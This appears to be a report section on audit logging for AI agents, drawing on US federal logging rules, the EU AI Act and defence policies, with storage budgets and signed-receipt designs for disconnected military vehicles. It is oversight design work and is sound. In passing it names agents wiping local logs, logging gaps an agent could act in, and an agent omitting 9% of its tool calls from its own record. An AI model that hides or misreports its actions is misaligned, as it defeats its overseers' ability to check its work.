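The order, OMB's *Improving the Federal Government’s Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (2021), is usually known as M-21-31. It followed the SolarWinds attack, in which intruders entered government networks through an update to widely used software. OMB ranked types of log by how useful they were for detecting attacks, and it rated agencies mainly by which types they kept. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in December 2023 how 23 civilian agencies had done. The last column comes from GAO's *Cybersecurity*:

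| Level | Logs the agency keeps | Deadline | Agencies in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, not effective | Only some of the most useful types, or none | none | 17 |
| 1, basic | All of the most useful types | 27 August 2022 | 3 |
| 2, intermediate | Those of intermediate use as well | 27 February 2023 | 0 |
| 3, advanced | Every type on OMB's list | 27 August 2023 | 3 |

For most types of log, agencies had to keep 12 months of entries in easily searchable storage and another 18 months in cheaper storage. OMB required only 72 hours of complete copies of network traffic, which take up far more space.

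OMB required each log entry to include the time to the millisecond and, where appropriate, the user's name and the command. It also wanted the text of database queries so that investigators could rerun them to find out what data someone took or inserted. An agent's log needs the same detail.

Even at level 1, agencies had to protect their logs cryptographically, check the hashes periodically and send an alert if logging stopped unexpectedly. They also had to forward entries to a central server in near real time, so the central copy would remain if an agent wiped the log on its own machine.

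But the same agency ran both the machine and the server. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI could request logs, but OMB's list of protections included no checkpoint held outside the agency. The rules therefore protected against intruders better than against a dishonest agency.

### Why most agencies missed the deadline

The count makes the agencies' logging look worse than it was, because a single non-compliant system was enough to keep an agency at level 0. An official at one agency told GAO that the agency had met 98% of the requirements for level 1 but still counted as level 0.

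Officials at 17 agencies cited a lack of money or other resources as an obstacle, and 17 agencies needed more storage. Twelve had trouble with old systems or gaps in their technology, and eight were short of staff. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years to comply unless it got enough money to hire contractors. Another expected to need a team three times as large.

One agency was collecting more than 7 terabytes of logs per day and keeping them for a year. To comply, it would have had to collect 70 terabytes per day. If it had kept all of that for 30 months, its archive would have grown from about 2,600 terabytes to about 64,000. The archive would have been smaller if some of the extra data was network traffic that the agency could delete after 72 hours.

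The three agencies that reached level 3 had advantages. The Department of Agriculture and the Small Business Administration had started combining their security operations before the memorandum came out. The National Science Foundation worked closely with the supplier of its log-analysis software and bought a better licence. An operator now introducing AI agents can plan logging from the start, which should cost less than adding it to dozens of old systems under a deadline.

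GAO urged the agencies to comply in full, warning that gaps in the logs would make attacks harder to detect and investigate. Its figures measure compliance but don't show how many attacks the extra logs would have revealed. According to the updated online version of GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), none of the 19 agencies given a logging recommendation had supplied enough evidence by May 2026 for GAO to close it.

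### The less demanding rules of 2026

OMB withdrew M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, with immediate effect. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), known as M-26-14, OMB director Russell Vought wrote that some requirements, such as keeping vast quantities of data without a clear use, had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies had needed new AI tools to make sense of the data.

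Agencies now have to keep logs for 12 months instead of 30, and the logs must be searchable for the first six months. Each system gets a level from 0 to 4, based partly on the percentage of its equipment that the logs cover, and an agency no longer fails because of a single missing log.

A system can meet level 3, which agencies must eventually reach, with logs covering as little as 81% of its equipment. Its inventory has to list at least 90% of the equipment, and the agency has to hold logs for at least 90% of what is on the inventory. An agent running on the other 19% might leave no record that investigators could find.

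The new rules also relax the protection of the logs themselves. Under M-21-31, agencies had to check hashes from level 1 onwards, but M-26-14 first mentions regular hashing at level 3. Level 4 requires two approvals before anyone disposes of old logs, which helps guard against self-serving deletions, but OMB has set no deadline for reaching it. A system can also reach level 3 with only three months of searchable logs, although the minimum elsewhere in the memorandum is six.

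CISA published the technical guidance for these rules on 20 August 2026 (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture*), and agencies' deadlines run from that date. Agencies had to submit their plans by 18 November, and they must reach level 1 by 18 December and level 3 by 6 July 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether the lower requirements have solved the problem.

According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA advises agencies to choose their logs based on what they would need to find out after an attack. A log that software has reduced to a summary can be useless even if it arrives on time. CISA also tells agencies to treat the output of AI tools as derived data, not as the authoritative record of an event, and to keep it linked to the original record. CISA wrote this about AI that helps analyse attacks, but the rule is also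 sensible for an agent's report of its own work.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its logging duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help employers choose staff. Three articles divide the work:

- **Article 12** requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
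- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same with the logs under its control.

Other laws can change the six-month period, and a longer one may be appropriate for the system's purpose. A supplier that hosts an agent may hold logs that its customer can't get. The customer would meet its own duty by keeping only the logs it controls, so it should secure access to the supplier's logs by contract.

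Under the Act, these duties were to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment adopted in July 2026 postponed them. Zhao and colleagues note that the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover.

The Act doesn't specify a log format, so companies are waiting for standards to provide one. On 28 August 2026, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached the final-draft stage, in which national standards bodies vote on the text. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in late September. A shared format would make it easier to compare different companies' records, though neither standard can ensure that a log is complete.

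The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, not who owns it. If an army lent a surveillance drone to the police, the drone's AI could come under the Act for that work, and the army would need the logs if the use counted as high-risk.

### Rules for armed forces

The US memoranda leave a similar gap. Both exempt national security systems, and M-26-14 also exempts certain systems of the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, so an armed force has to rely on its own rules.

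The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires AI in these weapons to comply with the department's ethical principles. One of those principles calls for auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. That principle mainly covers how engineers build a system. It doesn't call for a record of each action, or for anyone outside the system to keep one.

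The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that humans be clearly responsible for what AI systems do and that the relevant people have ways to understand the systems' output. A log would help with both, but the principles don't specify who should write it. A weapon whose own software wrote its only record could probably satisfy the wording of either country's principles, but that record would be weak evidence if the software was at fault.

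Advice specific to AI agents is newer. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists defence among the sectors where agents increasingly operate and treats accountability as a separate category of risk. NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the New Zealand page for the same guidance, lists security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand as co-authors. According to Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD’s ACSC and others to release guidance*, the US National Security Agency, one of the co-authors, encouraged defence organisations to adopt the recommendations. Units are not required to follow them.

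In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) suggested that organisations log their agents' actions and the outcomes of those actions, and have a way to halt the agents. Outcomes are harder to log than actions, since logging them for a drone may require a camera or another sensor.

### A budget for 100,000 tool calls a day

If a military headquarters ran agents that made 100,000 tool calls a day, a little over one per second, receipts the size of Sello's would take up about 47 megabytes a day. Signing them all would take less than a minute of processor time.

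To show later what an agent read or sent, the headquarters must also store the inputs and outputs behind the hashes. The table assumes that the text going in and out averages 20 kilobytes per call, and that the agents also receive 1,000 images of 5 megabytes each and 100 hours of compressed video a day. The retention periods are the EU's minimum, the current US rule and the US rule of 2021:

| Record | Per day | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |
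|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts | 47 MB | 8.5 GB | 17 GB | 43 GB |
| Text | 2 GB | 365 GB | 730 GB | 1.8 TB |
| Images | 5 GB | 0.9 TB | 1.8 TB | 4.6 TB |
| Video | 90 GB | 16 TB | 33 TB | 82 TB |
| Total | 97 GB | 18 TB | 35 TB | 89 TB |

The receipts make up about 0.05% of the total, and the video makes up 93%. The archive is still small by government standards. One agency that GAO surveyed collected almost 15 terabytes of logs a day, about 150 times as much.

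If a second writer also kept a full copy, a year's records would take up about 71 terabytes. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing them would cost about $17,000 a year. Secure military storage and equipment that had to survive in the field would cost more.

The headquarters could save most of this by deleting video early, but it would lose the evidence in it. A reasonable compromise would be to keep all the text, but only the video from around important actions, such as a weapon release. The headquarters should set this rule in advance, because staff who chose which videos to keep after something had gone wrong could delete the ones that embarrassed them.

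Reading the records is likely to cost more than storing them. Suppose the software compares two records of every call and finds a mismatch in one out of 1,000, or 100 a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, the work would take about 117 hours a week, enough for three full-time staff. At an assumed $150,000 a year each, they would cost $450,000 a year, 26 times as much as the storage.

This estimate depends heavily on the quality of the software. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, SWE-agent left 9% of its tool calls out of its record. At that rate, the headquarters would face 9,000 mismatches a day, and nobody could investigate them all. Fixing the harness would be a better use of money than hiring more staff. The software could group the remaining mismatches by cause and put those involving irreversible actions first.

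### Keys, secrecy and privacy

Each vehicle and gateway needs its own signing key, so that an enemy who captures one can't forge records for the others. The headquarters has to replace these keys regularly and revoke any that it loses. It must keep the old public keys for at least as long as the receipts. If 500 devices each need a new key every year, staff would replace about two keys every working day.

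Secrecy makes the staffing problem worse. A log that combines records from many systems may reveal things that no single system's records do, such as the pattern of a unit's movements, so fewer people may be allowed to read it. GAO found a related shortage at civilian agencies, at least two of which had too few staff with security clearance to analyse classified threat information.

The headquarters can let an investigator without clearance check part of a record. When the software makes a receipt, it hashes each field together with a long random number, stores the number with the field, and signs the list of hashes. The headquarters can later release the time and the tool's name, with their random numbers, and withhold the coordinates and the random number stored with them. The investigator can check the released fields against the signed list, but without that number can't work out the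 coordinates by hashing every likely location.

Privacy limits what the headquarters should keep. An agent that arranges a medical evacuation may receive a soldier's health records, and a complete log would duplicate them. Zhao and colleagues recommend that a second writer keep only the fields an auditor needs to reach a verdict, with limits on who can read them and for how long.

The headquarters could also encrypt each stored output with a separate key and destroy that key when the retention period ends. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable, including any on forgotten backups, and leaves the chain of receipts intact. But the same method would let a dishonest operator destroy evidence quickly, so destroying a key early should require approval from someone outside the unit.

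### When the link fails or must stay silent

M-21-31 required agencies to forward their logs in near real time. A military vehicle often can't do this, either because the enemy is jamming its radio or because a transmission would reveal its position. It can still sign its own receipts, since its key is on board, but it can't get a signature or a timestamp from anyone else until it regains contact. Its software has to queue the records and send them later:

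1. After each tool call, the software numbers the receipt, links it to the previous one and signs it. It saves copies in two separate memory units.
2. When the link returns, the vehicle first sends a signed checkpoint with the number of receipts and the latest hash.
3. Headquarters timestamps the checkpoint. One timestamp covers the whole chain.
4. The vehicle sends the receipts, then the inputs and outputs, with the most important ones first.
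5. Headquarters checks everything against the checkpoint and returns a signed acknowledgment. Only then does the vehicle delete its copies.

Suppose a vehicle has no contact between 08:00 and 14:00 and makes one tool call per second. It will have 21,600 receipts, or about 10 megabytes. A radio that carries 57,600 bits per second would need 23 minutes to send them, even if it sent nothing else. The checkpoint is only about 100 bytes and takes a fraction of a second to send, so the vehicle should send it first in case it loses contact again.

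The timestamp shows that the receipts existed by 14:00, but the vehicle could have made them all at 13:59. Headquarters can narrow this down by broadcasting a new random number every ten minutes. A vehicle can receive the broadcast without transmitting anything, and its software adds the latest number to each receipt. A receipt with the 10:20 number can't have been made before 10:20. It could still have been made later than its stated time, because the vehicle might have saved the number and used it afterwards.

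If the enemy destroys the vehicle, what headquarters can establish depends on how much had arrived:

| Last item to arrive | What headquarters knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The 08:00 upload | What the vehicle recorded before 08:00 | Whether it did anything afterwards |
| The 14:00 checkpoint | How many receipts the vehicle had made, and a hash for checking any copies that turn up | What the receipts contain |
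| The receipts | Which tools the agent called and what results they reported | What was in the messages and images |
| The inputs and outputs | Everything the vehicle recorded up to the upload | Whether the tools and sensors were right |

A vehicle can reduce the loss by passing copies of its records to nearby units over a cable or a short-range link that the enemy is unlikely to detect. It could also carry a memory unit built to survive a crash, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Both options add equipment that the enemy might capture. The software can encrypt the records with a public key and keep the matching private key at headquarters, as Sello does for an agent's owner. The enemy could then destroy the queued records but not read them.

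Planned silence also needs a time limit. If headquarters got an alert whenever a vehicle stopped sending logs, as M-21-31 required for agencies' systems, planned silences would trigger alerts too. A unit can avoid this by agreeing beforehand when it will next make contact, so that headquarters investigates only if the unit is late.

Until the records arrive, headquarters should treat the outcomes of the vehicle's actions as unknown. It can make some actions safe to repeat. If every resupply order has a unique number and the depot ignores duplicates, headquarters can send an order again without knowing whether the first one got through. Repeating a weapon release command could cause a second strike, so someone would first have to find out whether the weapon had left its rack.
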